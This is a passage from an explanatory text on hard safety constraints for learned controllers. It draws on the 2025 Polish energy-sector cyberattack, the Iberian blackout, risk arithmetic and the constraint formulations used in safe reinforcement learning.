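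The theorem holds, but the practical danger is less certain. In a longer version of the paper under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) demonstrate the attacks in simulation and list several obstacles to carrying them out. An attacker needs the grid's current layout, which changes with maintenance and equipment failures. They also need to alter readings either at the meters, which are often in guarded substations, or on the way to the estimator. The DC model is inaccurate for large grids, and experienced operators may notice something is wrong.

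One defence is to protect enough meters that their readings alone would determine the whole state. If Hp is the rows of the matrix for these meters, then Hp c is zero only if c is zero, so any false change in the state would have to alter at least one protected reading. This works only while the protection holds and the operator's model of the grid is correct. Authentication can show that a message came from the right meter unaltered, but it doesn't help if the attacker controls the meter. Operators can also compare the estimate with forecasts or with readings from instruments that use a separate communication path.

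Lin and colleagues recommend combining network monitoring with a physical model. When the monitoring finds suspicious activity, the model estimates how it would affect the process. This can catch a correctly formatted command with dangerous consequences, but only if the model has trustworthy measurements and finishes before the command takes effect.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during low temperatures and snowstorms, an attacker struck energy sites across Poland. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published in January 2026 by CERT Polska, the country's national cybersecurity response team, covers attacks on at least 30 wind and solar farms, a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, and a manufacturing company. The team's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published that August, adds a second, smaller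 heat and power plant. CERT Polska attributes the attacks in the first report to a single actor, whose infrastructure overlaps with that of a group known as Static Tundra or Berserk Bear.

At the wind and solar farms, the attacker damaged the equipment that carries readings and commands between each site's substation and the local distribution operator. The operators lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely. The attack was easier because firewalls accepted logins from the internet without a second factor and many devices still had default passwords. In two cases the attacker also disabled protection relays.

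The farms kept generating electricity because they did not need the damaged equipment to do so. This was partly luck, since CERT Polska judged that the attacker had enough access to put generation at risk. But analyses indicated that the Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. Operational security would therefore have limited the consequences of the cybersecurity failure.

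Suspicious activity at the large heat and power plant began between March and May 2025. The attacker stole information and passwords, and on 29 December launched software designed to destroy files. The plant's security software detected changes to decoy files and stopped the destruction on more than 100 machines where it had already begun. A second attempt that day also failed.

The attacker got closer to the physical process at the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. Around 7 in the morning, its industrial controllers went into stop mode, and a new password kept the staff from restarting them. A steam turbine and the water treatment system shut down. At about 7:30, the operators began resetting the controllers to factory settings and reloading their programs from backups, while the attacker stayed in the network until after 10. The outage was short, and no customer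 lost heat or electricity.

The attacker had reached the plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a distribution operator used to communicate with both sites. The operator required its data traffic to use a restricted serial connection, and the wind farm complied. But no requirement covered the administration port of the farm's mobile router, and the private network let devices at different sites contact one another. CERT Polska found the second weakness was common in Poland. It recommends isolating such devices from each other and treating the private network as untrusted.

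The plant's staff didn't recognise the attack at first. Maintenance was under way, so they assumed a contractor had made a mistake, and they reported the shutdown for information only. CERT Polska investigated because it already knew of the other incidents. Lin and colleagues had made the general point that an attack and an accident can have the same physical effect, so the effect alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

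### Whether an intrusion that leaves supply intact is a violation

The attack violated all three kinds of cybersecurity requirement. The attacker read confidential files, changed the software of substation equipment and made remote control unavailable. But the farms and the smaller plant still met the requirement to keep customers supplied with heat and power. An operator that reported only the continued supply would leave out the security violations, which are more useful to know about.

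It is less clear whether anyone's operational security requirements were violated. CERT Polska reports no effect on the national grid's stability. The Guideline's 30-minute condition for an emergency probably didn't apply, because it concerns the transmission operator's tools, whereas the farms had lost contact with distribution operators.

Losing contact with a wind farm can make a grid insecure even if every flow and voltage stays the same. In the two-line example with a 15-minute rating, the grid was secure because the operator could tell a wind farm to cut its output by 20 MW. If an attacker removes that ability and the operator has no substitute, the grid no longer complies with the N-1 rule. Losing contact with the 30 farms may still have been only a nuisance for the grid as a whole that day, if it could have lost all of them without trouble.

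The disabled relays are a more direct reason for concern. MITRE uses the term "loss of protection" for attacks on the functions that limit the effects of faults. If the two relays were the main protection for a line or transformer, a short circuit there would have lasted until backup protection responded. The operator's bill for lost supply would have reflected the loss of protection only if a fault occurred.

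Still, reading an email about maintenance is much less serious than stopping a turbine. The severity rating of an intrusion into a control loop should depend on which measurements, commands or protective functions the operator lost, for how long, and which contingencies the system could no longer survive in the meantime. The intrusion into the smaller plant's controllers would rank near the top by this standard, even though the plant's customers noticed nothing.

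### When safety and security conflict

Safety systems often protect equipment by shutting it down. A relay disconnects an overloaded line, and a turbine stops if it spins too fast. This is usually the right response to an accident, but it also lets an attacker stop the turbine by falsifying the speed reading, without defeating the safety system.

The gas model of Burmester and colleagues divides unsafe states into critical ones, from which the system can recover, and terminal ones, from which it cannot. In a terminal state, the system reduces all gas flows to zero. Excessive flow, large leaks, and any excess in Ukraine's share beyond a small tolerance all count as terminal. An attacker who could falsify the measurement of that share could therefore make the system cut off everyone's gas to enforce the limit on it.

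For some processes, stopping is itself dangerous. MITRE's entry on loss of control cites a 2014 German government report on an attack on a steel mill, where the uncontrolled shutdown of a blast furnace caused damage and unsafe conditions. Disconnecting a power line protects that line but shifts its power to others, as in the two-line example. Engineers therefore have to define a safe response for each process, and sometimes for each of its states.

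Redundant sensors help less against attackers than against accidents. Suppose a plant has three speed sensors and shuts down only if at least two report a dangerous speed. If each independently gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000, the probability that two or more do so on the same day is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. An attacker can destroy that independence. If all three sensors send their readings over the same network connection, an attacker who breaks into it could falsify all of them. Separate connections reduce this risk, but they cost more and add equipment to maintain.

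Security measures can also interfere with safety. Checking the sender of every message takes time, and a relay has to act quickly. A password meant to keep out attackers can also lock out an operator in an emergency, and the attacker at the smaller Polish plant used one to lock operators out. Conversely, remote access lets staff respond quickly at an unmanned substation but also gives an attacker a way in.

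Even a good recovery can destroy evidence. The operators of the smaller plant were right to restore their controllers quickly, since people depended on the heat. But the factory reset deleted the controllers' logs, and Siemens, the manufacturer, confirmed that the logs could not be recovered. CERT Polska had to reconstruct the attack from its effects and from records on other equipment, which took more than three months.

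## Why one violation can cost so much

The argument for hard constraints on learned controllers starts from the premise that some violations do more harm than any gain in performance can justify. Its supporters give four reasons: some harm is irreversible, events can happen faster than people can react, failures can cascade, and a software fault is present in every unit that runs the same code. The premise clearly doesn't cover minor violations such as a voltage of 1.051 for one second, and much of the disagreement is about which violations it covers.

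### Where large losses come from

Many errors do little lasting harm because someone can correct them afterwards. A warehouse can repack a box, and a grid operator who buys too much reserve loses only the money. But a death is permanent, and a large transformer that burns out can take more than a year to replace. Permanent harm also rules out the usual way of improving a controller, which is to let it make mistakes and learn from them.

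Human supervision prevents harm only if the supervisor has time to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it. Power grid operators often have enough time when a line is overheating, but much less when voltages rise or fall uncontrollably. A remote assistant can advise a driverless car about a parked bus but has no time to brake for a child.

Cascades turn small failures into large ones. Suppose each failure causes λ further failures on average, with λ below 1. One initial failure then leads to an average total of

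1 + λ + λ² + λ³ + … = 1/(1 − λ)

That is 2 failures if λ is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. If λ reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the cascade can continue until nothing is left to fail. In real grids λ changes as a cascade spreads, but the model shows why margins matter so much. A small disturbance is enough to make a component fail when it is already near its limit. A controller that saves money by running everything closer to its limits could raise λ from 0.5 to 0.9, and nobody would notice on a normal day.

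Shared software has a similar effect. Suppose each of 3,000 cars has a one in 1,000 chance of making a dangerous error each day. If the errors are independent, the fleet makes about three a day, and 20 in one day would practically never happen. If an unusual condition triggers the same fault in every car, the fleet makes no errors on an average of 999 days out of 1,000 and 3,000 errors on the remaining day. The average number of errors is the same, but emergency services can cope with three crashes a day and not with 3,000.

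Waymo's school bus recall covered 3,067 vehicles because they all had the affected software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Shared software also helps with repairs, because one update can correct a whole fleet in days, provided the company has found the fault and the update works.

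### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from operators and regulators to investigate. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the panel's final report, published in March 2026, and describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first of its kind. It was caused by voltages that were too high, whereas earlier blackouts on the continent had other causes, such as overloaded lines.

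High voltage mostly comes from a surplus of reactive power, which flows back and forth between pieces of equipment without delivering any net energy. Engineers measure it in megavars (MVAr). Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Power lines absorb it when heavily loaded and produce it when lightly loaded, so voltages tend to rise when little power is flowing.

Spain had weak control over its reactive power that day. Several large conventional plants absorbed less than the rules asked of them. Renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, as Spanish regulations required, which means that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they produced and took no account of the voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, give the relationship as

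ΔQ = tan(arccos pf) × ΔP

where ΔP is the change in a plant's output, ΔQ is the change in the reactive power it absorbs, and pf is the power factor. At a power factor of 0.98 the multiplier is about 0.2, so plants that cut their output by 500 MW also stop absorbing about 100 MVAr, even if the voltage is already too high. Operators could compensate with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but they had to switch these by hand.

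In the half hour before the blackout, power flows and voltages on the European grid oscillated twice, starting at 12:03 and 12:19. Spanish and French operators followed their agreed procedure by reducing Spain's exports to France and connecting more lines, 11 of them according to *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026). The oscillations subsided, but both measures raised the voltage, because the existing lines carried less power and the extra lines produced more reactive power. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors when the oscillations pulled voltages down. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use, according to ENTSO-E's press briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026).

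The collapse then took about 90 seconds. The times below come from that briefing, from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and, for the final entry, from Digital Substation, a trade publication.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise at many points; large renewable plants begin a reduction of about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW of generation |
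| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, with 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

Each plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so its loss pushed the voltage higher and tripped relays at more plants. The loss of the Granada transformer alone removed 165 MVAr of absorption, more than the 500 MW reduction had removed in the minute before. Albustami and Taha cite the final report's finding that manual control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only automatic equipment could have limited the voltage.

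Automatic load shedding worked as its designers intended, but they had designed it for a shortage of generation. When voltages are already too high, load shedding can raise them further, because disconnecting customers lightens the load on the lines.

The blackout cut off all the power that customers were using in mainland Spain (25,638 MW) and mainland Portugal (5,900 MW), together about 89 times the 355 MW that the Granada transformer disconnected. Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 the next morning, after about 12 hours, and Spain's at around 4:00, after almost 16. Several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid from local power plants failed, and phone systems at some generators and distribution companies had stopped working.

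### What the blackout cost

Estimates of Spain's economic loss differ by a factor of at least four. The business lobby CEOE put it at €1.6 billion, or 0.1% of GDP (Insurance Journal, 2025). The Spanish government's preliminary upper limit was €800 million, split evenly between lost consumer spending and lost industrial production (Catalan News, *Spain estimates blackout losses at up to €800m*, 2025). CaixaBank Research estimated the net effect on the quarter's GDP at less than €400 million. Some of the gap arises because people caught up afterwards. The government said shoppers made up about a third of the lost spending within two days.

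The deaths are harder to count. Officials confirmed seven in Spain and one in Portugal, and four of the eight involved dangers such as fumes or fire from substitutes for mains power. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, compared the deaths that followed with the number their model predicted for a week without a blackout. They estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain by the end of the second day after the blackout (95% interval 28 to 300), most of them among women aged 85 and over. They found no clear increase in Portugal. Spain also showed no clear increase over the full week, possibly because some very frail people died a few days earlier than they otherwise would have. The blackout therefore probably killed far more people than officials counted, though many of them may have been close to death already.

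### A grid that had passed its checks

Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that regional coordination centres, which check operators' plans across borders, had found no violations of the N-1 rule in that day's plans. Digital Substation also reports that the operators' joint calculations showed the grid was N-1 secure throughout the morning.

Those calculations may have been correct within their scope. As Albustami and Taha explain, ordinary contingency analysis checks line flows and transmission voltages only once the grid has settled after a loss. It does not check whether the voltage inside a solar farm will reach the trip setting of the farm's own relay in the seconds before the grid settles. When the Granada transformer tripped, the voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kV, within both Spain's limit and the stricter European limit of 420 kV. The first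 large disconnection therefore happened while the nearest grid voltage was normal.

Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, concluded that a series of events had "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". This is true if every disconnection counts as a separate accident, but the later disconnections were at least partly caused by the earlier ones. A simulation that leaves out such effects can't show that a grid will survive the loss of one component.

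The panel did not assign blame for the blackout, and Red Eléctrica and the generating companies have interests in different interpretations of it. The evening before, a generator in Andalusia had become unavailable. According to ESIG's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a set of slides on the panel's earlier factual report, Red Eléctrica found a replacement for the night and then judged, after a security assessment, that it did not need one for the rest of the day. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, adds that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled for that day than for any other in 2025.

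The permitted voltage range was a more basic weakness. Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV grids between 380 and 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV at times. Its generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they had entered service. This left at most 5 kV between the highest permitted voltage and the level above which generators could disconnect en masse, and some plants had no margin. Many plants also had relays that tripped earlier than the rules allowed.

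A controller with a hard limit of 435 kV could have held every voltage at 434 kV, recorded no violations and left the grid 1 kV from a cascade. A limit protects a system only if it is set far enough from the point where failures begin to spread, and the necessary distance depends on how quickly the controls can act.

The official incident scale had a similar gap. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025* (2026), a Spanish blog post, reproduces the part of the final report that classifies the violations. The voltage in Spain was above 1.1 times nominal for 16 seconds, but the scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The scale therefore registered the blackout but not the overvoltage that caused it.

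The panel did not list a learned controller among the causes, and Spain's energy minister said there was no sign of a cyberattack, DW reported. The blackout shows how much harm a voltage cascade can do and how fast it can spread, but it is not evidence that learned controllers are dangerous. It also shows what happens when many units behave the same way. Renewable plants all over Spain followed the same fixed power factor rule, and rooftop solar units, which grid operators could neither see nor control, tripped in large numbers as the voltage rose. A learned controller running at hundreds of plants could create the same kind of dependence on shared behaviour.

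### Probability times severity

Engineers usually define the risk from an event as its probability multiplied by its severity, and add up these products if several events are possible. An error rate that is acceptable for one task can therefore be unacceptable for another. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. If a failed attempt costs one euro of a worker's time, the risk is four cents per attempt, which a factory might accept.

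A grid controller that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. At 96% success it would get about 4,200 of them wrong. If only one in 10,000 of those errors started a blackout costing €2 billion, the expected loss would still be about €840 million a year.

Now suppose that a new controller saves €20 million a year but raises the annual probability of a €2 billion blackout by p. These figures are invented, though the second is not far above CEOE's estimate for Spain. The average net gain per year, in millions of euros, is

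20 − 2,000 p

The controller breaks even at p = 0.01, or 1% a year, which allows about one fatal decision in ten million. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes an estimate of one or two major power outages a year worldwide. Across roughly 200 countries, that is between 0.5% and 1% per country per year. The figure is crude, since countries differ and many share a grid, but it suggests that doubling the usual risk would cancel most or all of the controller's savings.

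The result depends heavily on the savings. If better switching saved Britain £75 million a year, the upper end of NESO's estimate, the break-even point would be a little over 4%. On these figures, a controller that saved €5 billion a year would be worth having even if it caused two such blackouts every year. Taken literally, the premise is therefore false for a blackout like Spain's, because large enough savings can outweigh a loss of 0.1% of GDP. It is more plausible for the savings a controller can realistically achieve, and more plausible still if averages understate the danger, which they can do in several ways.

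Suppose the true value of p is 2%. The controller then loses €20 million a year on average, but no single year has that outcome. The chance that it causes no blackout in 20 years is 0.98^20, or about two in three. If it causes none, the operator will have saved €400 million and will have good reason to consider the controller a success.

The severity may be as uncertain as the probability. Imagine that 99% of blackouts cost €100 million and 1% cost €190 billion because the power stays off for weeks. The average is about €2 billion, almost all from the rare kind. But a record of 50 past blackouts would have a 60% chance of containing none of the rare kind. An analyst using a record without any would estimate the average cost at €100 million and the break-even probability at 20% a year, which is 20 times too high. Cascades make this sort of distribution likely because, when λ is close to 1,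 most chains of failures stop early and a few become enormous.

Averages also don't show who bears the loss. A company worth €1 billion can't lose more than that, so its break-even point is 2%, even though society's is 1%. Averages are most useful to someone who takes many small, independent risks, such as an insurer with a million policies. They are less useful for a country with one national grid or a fleet in which every car runs the same software. The expected return J(π) is an average, so it has all these weaknesses.

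Engineers still have to consider probabilities, because a rule against any chance of catastrophe would also forbid existing controllers, including human ones. But a controller whose average benefit is only slightly positive should not run a grid, since a small error in estimating p or the severity would make that benefit negative.

### Protective layers

A critic can reply that most violations do no harm, because engineers expect them and build in several layers of protection. For example, EPRI's review notes that the Spanish grid had repeatedly exceeded its voltage limits before, and that overvoltage protection had often disconnected generators and customers, without a general blackout. On this view, the controller doesn't need hard constraints of its own, because the relays will catch its errors.

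This is correct about most violations, but the layers have to be independent and suited to the hazard, and on 28 April they were neither. Overvoltage relays drove the cascade by protecting individual plants. Load shedding protected against falling frequency and could not bring down a rising voltage. The operators, who formed the manual layer, were also busy. EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions affecting voltage that morning, and suggests that so many can impair operators' awareness of the grid's state.

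Spain's earlier violations don't settle the matter either, because in each case the layers may have worked, or the margin may only have been large enough that day.

### The cost of refusing a better controller

Keeping an old controller carries risks too. Spain's renewable plants could technically adjust their reactive power to the voltage, but the rules did not require them to. According to UKERC, Red Eléctrica had identified the problem and was waiting for regulators to approve new requirements when the blackout happened. The panel recommends automatic voltage control at generators and automatic switching of shunt reactors. Faster approval of better controllers might therefore have prevented the blackout. These are conventional controllers that follow simple rules, so the example supports automation in general more than learning, but delaying a learned controller that worked would also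 carry risks.

Caution can be very expensive. Since the blackout, Red Eléctrica has run more gas plants to support the voltage and has curtailed more wind and solar power. Daví-Arderius and Graf (2026), in *Iberian Peninsula Blackout*, estimate that this adds roughly €1.2 billion a year to redispatch costs, plus €436 million in climate damage. The total is about equal to CEOE's estimate of the blackout's cost. Judged on averages alone, the extra caution would make sense only if Spain would otherwise have such a blackout nearly every year. Adding €3 million for each of the 167 estimated deaths changes that threshold only to one blackout every 15 months.

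The estimate is rough because it extrapolates from March to June data. GDP also leaves out fear, discomfort and what households would have paid to keep their power. Spain may be overpaying for safety, or it may be paying to avoid something worse than the last blackout. Either way, the comparison weakens the claim that grid safety is worth any price.

Refusing to deploy automated cars can lead to more deaths. About 40,000 people a year die in crashes in the United States, nearly all of them involving human drivers. If automated cars replaced every human driver and caused 10% fewer deaths, each year of delay would mean about 4,000 additional deaths, even if the cars sometimes killed people whom a human driver would have spared. Someone who counted only the new controller's violations, and not the harm caused by the human drivers it would replace, would make the wrong choice in this case.

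These costs are a stronger argument against banning learned controllers than against constraining them. Suppose the controller in the invented example adds 2 percentage points to the annual probability of a blackout, so that it loses €20 million a year on average. If a constraint blocks its most dangerous actions, lowers the savings by €5 million and cuts the added probability to 0.1 percentage points, the controller gains €13 million a year on average.

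## What makes a constraint hard

*Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) distinguishes three levels of constraint. If the constraint is a voltage limit, a soft constraint only encourages the controller to stay within the limit, a probabilistic one requires this with a stated probability, and a hard one requires it always. Each level covers several mathematical forms, and the form determines which violations a trained controller may still commit.

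All the forms below use a violation cost c(x, a), which is 0 if state x and action a meet the requirement and positive (usually 1) if they do not.

### A penalty in the reward

The weakest form subtracts the violation cost from the reward:

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ ( R(x(t), a(t)) − λ c(x(t), a(t)) ) ]

The designers choose the weight λ, which acts as the price of a violation. Suppose preventing an overload takes €100 of redispatch. If λ is worth €80, the best controller lets the line overload every time. If λ is worth €120, it prevents the overload, but would still allow one on a day when redispatch costs €150.

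In some problems, a large enough penalty for violating a limit can work as well as a hard limit. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that this holds for convex problems, where any local optimum is also the best solution overall. If the penalty is proportional to the size of the violation and large enough, the optimiser finds the same solution as under the hard limit, and it violates the limit only when no solution satisfies it. But choosing which power lines to switch is not a convex problem, and a trained network only approximates the best solution, so a learned grid controller can't rely on this result.

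*LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how a hard limit becomes a penalty in practice. Its original formulation has current and voltage limits that must hold at every step. An agent that receives only "feasible" or "infeasible" gets little information about how to improve, so the paper replaces the limits with a weighted sum of the share of buses outside the voltage band and the share of lines that are overloaded. A line 1% over its limit then counts as much as a line at twice its limit. The weights are also hard to justify. The paper gives the training weights as 0.9 for voltages and 0.1 for overloads, but its safety score puts 0.9 on overloads and 0.1 on voltages. This may be a slip, but nothing in the method shows which version is right.

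### A budget for violations

A constrained Markov decision process keeps the reward and the violations apart. ("Markov" means that, apart from chance, the next state depends only on the present state and action.) The designers set a budget d instead of a price:

maximise J(π) subject to Jc(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(x(t), a(t)) ] ≤ d

According to *Safe Score Matching* (2026), most methods for safe learning by trial and error use this form. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe the standard way to solve it, which combines the two quantities in a Lagrangian:

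L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ ( Jc(π) − d )

For a fixed λ this is the penalty problem again. The difference is that the algorithm now adjusts the price as training goes on:

λ ← max( 0, λ + α ( Jc(π) − d ) )

where α is a step size. The price rises while the controller is over budget and falls while it is under. With d = 1, α = 2 and λ = 10, a controller that averages four violations raises the price to 16. If it then averages half a violation, the price drops to 15. Ideally λ settles where the controller just meets the budget. In practice, *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports, the price tends to react late and then overshoot, so that the controller alternates between violations and excessive caution.

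Even a controller that fully meets its violation budget does so only on average. Suppose a grid is controlled in five-minute steps, all weighted equally, with a budget of one violating step a day. Controller A overloads a line for one step every day. Controller B has 99 clean days and then overloads the line for 100 consecutive steps, or more than eight hours. Both average one violating step a day, so both meet the budget. But a line with a 15-minute emergency rating can tolerate A's five-minute overloads but not B's long one.

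When a constraint limits only average damage, the damage done by the optimal controller can vary widely from run to run. In a small example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), the controller chooses at each step to go left, which earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, or to go right, which ends the run. If average damage may not exceed 5, the optimal controller goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. One run in six has no damage, about one in three has more than 5 units, and about one in 38 has 20 or more. If damage may not exceed 5 in any run, the optimal controller goes left exactly five times and earns the same average reward. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, call constraints on averages "typically insufficient for most engineering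 systems".

Some stricter budgets do distinguish A from B. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) include a cap on the total cost of every run, with probability one. They show that this amounts to a limit on each step, because the controller can track its remaining budget and never exceed it. Kushwaha and colleagues describe limits on conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst few percent of cases. Over the worst 1% of days, A averages one violating step and B averages 100.

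### A limit on the probability of violation

A probabilistic constraint limits the chance that anything goes wrong during a whole period of T steps:

P( c(x(t), a(t)) = 0 for every t from 1 to T ) ≥ 1 − δ

Bloor and colleagues instead set a limit for each step separately. The two approaches differ because a small risk per step adds up. If each step is safe with probability 99.9% and the steps are independent, the chance of completing a day's 288 steps without a violation is 0.999^288, or about 75%.

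Violations may not be independent. If they cluster so strongly that any day with a violation has one at every step, only 0.1% of days contain any. The share can't exceed 28.8%, because the chance that at least one event happens is never more than the sum of the separate chances. To guarantee that at most 0.1% of days contain a violation, however the violations cluster, engineers would need to keep the risk per step to about 3.5 in a million.

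The same inequality connects probabilities with budgets. Wachi and colleagues show that the chance of any violation is never more than the expected number of violating steps. A budget of 0.001 violating steps a day therefore guarantees that at most 0.1% of days contain a violation. Limiting violations to 0.1% of days doesn't guarantee that budget, though, since each of those days could contain 288 violating steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable budget can imply a probability limit, but that the two formulations are not equivalent.

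A probability limit also doesn't account for how bad a violation is. If B's bad day comes at random, B has a 1% chance of a violation each day, while A has a 100% chance. B would therefore meet a 1% limit and A would not, even though the line's owner would prefer A.

### No violations

The next form allows no violations, with probability one:

P( c(x(t), a(t)) = 0 for every t ) = 1

Since the cost is never negative, this is the same as a budget of zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues for that budget because any positive threshold reflects an arbitrary idea of acceptable risk, and setting one confuses what the designers want with what makes training work.

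For some systems, no controller can meet this requirement. Engineers often model disturbances with a normal distribution, which gives even enormous disturbances a tiny but nonzero probability. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that a system exposed to unbounded disturbances will, with probability one, eventually leave any bounded set of states. A designer can then promise only a low probability of violation over a finite number of steps.

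The strictest form uses no probabilities at all:

c(x(t), a(t)) = 0 for every t and every sequence w(0), w(1), … with each w(t) in W

Here W is a set of disturbances that the designers specify. The N-1 rule has this form, with the contingency list as W. The guarantee is absolute for disturbances in W but does not cover any others. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) objects that engineers rarely know the bounds on disturbances in practice, and that designs that assume them are overly conservative.

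| Constraint | A: one overloaded step every day | B: 100 overloaded steps on one day in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at most one violating step a day | meets it | meets it |
| At most one violating step on any day | meets it | breaks it |
| Average of at most one over the worst 1% of days | meets it | breaks it |
| A violation on at most 1% of days | breaks it | meets it |
| No violations, with probability one | breaks it | breaks it |
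| No violations for any disturbance in W | breaks it | breaks it only if W includes the cause of the bad day |

### Why a limit on the present state is not enough

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle that blocks the road. Its brakes take effect after half a second and then slow it by 6 m/s every second. It covers 20 × 0.5 = 10 m during the delay and 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 m while braking, so it needs 43.3 m to stop. If the car is 40 m from the obstacle, a monitor that checks only for contact would report no violation. But the car can no longer avoid a collision, and even with full braking it will hit the obstacle at about 6 m/s.

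A useful constraint must therefore cover the future. The recoverable set K is the largest set of states within the limits that has the following property:

for every x in K, some allowed action a keeps f(x, a, w) in K for every w in W

The definition refers to K on both sides, and this is what makes the guarantee last. Each safe step leads to a state from which another safe step exists. Schoellig and colleagues call a set with this property control invariant. For the braking car, with gap d and speed v, the recoverable set consists of the states where

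d ≥ 0.5 v + v² / 12

At 40 m the car would have been recoverable at 19.1 m/s, less than 1 m/s slower.

The size of the set of recoverable states depends on what the designers assume. If a wet road might cut the braking to 3 m/s², a car that can't tell whether the road is wet needs nearly 77 m to stop. Even when a safe action exists, the controller may not choose it. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) therefore defines a separate set for each controller, containing the states from which that controller will keep the constraints. A controller that never brakes harder than 4 m/s², for the passengers' comfort, needs 60 m, so it will crash from 50 m even though harder braking could stop the car in time.

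Power grids have similar points of no return. In the earlier two-line example, the overload could last 15 minutes and the wind farm needed 10 to relieve it. Once more than 5 minutes have passed without a call to the wind farm, the operator can't keep the line within its time limit unless there is another remedy, even though the line is still within its rating. The state has to include how long the overload has lasted so that the controller can tell whether it can still be relieved in time.

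The same problem can arise with traffic rules, even when there is no physical danger. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a planner that obeys every rule within its short planning horizon until the car is close to a traffic sign, by which point it can no longer avoid breaking a rule.

According to Hao and colleagues, an expected cost, which is an average, does not directly show whether the current action is pushing the system towards a future violation, and the controller has less to learn from as violations become rarer. The recoverable set would show this, but it is hard to compute. Schoellig and colleagues explain that the classical method evaluates a grid of points across all possible states, and the computation required grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. With 100 values for each quantity, the method needs 10,000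 points for a car described by gap and speed, and 10²⁰ for a system with ten quantities. A national power grid has thousands of quantities.

### Physics, equipment and law

Some constraints are impossible to break. Zhang and colleagues include the power-flow equations among the constraints of their switching problem, but the power in a network must balance whatever the controller does, so a plan that violates these equations is a wrong forecast. Similarly, if a controller plans to brake a car at 12 m/s² on a road that allows only 6, the car will stop later than planned. Such constraints belong in the model f, and a controller that gets them wrong will misjudge whether it meets all the others.

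Equipment limits are different because a controller can break them, but doing so causes damage or trips a relay. A car can also physically break traffic laws. These laws have exceptions, vary from place to place, and can start to apply at a particular moment, such as when a school bus extends its stop arm.

Limits on actions are usually easier to guarantee than limits on states. Software can restrict a steering command to the permitted range, but the voltage at a bus depends on disturbances as well as on the controller. *Safe Learning in Robotics* notes that designers typically make action limits hard and may leave state limits soft.

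*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation could be catastrophic, such as collisions and grid voltage limits, and soft constraints for preferences and small, recoverable excursions, such as a slight overspeed. By that standard, voltage belongs in both groups. A grid can recover from a slight overvoltage lasting a second, but it may not recover once generators have begun to disconnect in large numbers. A designer could put a soft limit at the edge of the normal band and a hard limit well short of the level where generators trip. Spain's rules in April 2025 left at most 5 kV between the normal band and that trip level.

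### When constraints conflict

Suppose the car 40 m from the obstacle has an empty lane beside it, across a solid line. If the car can swerve in time and the controller is allowed to cross the line, the state is recoverable. If a hard constraint forbids crossing solid lines, a crash is certain, even though the same constraint protects people in ordinary traffic.

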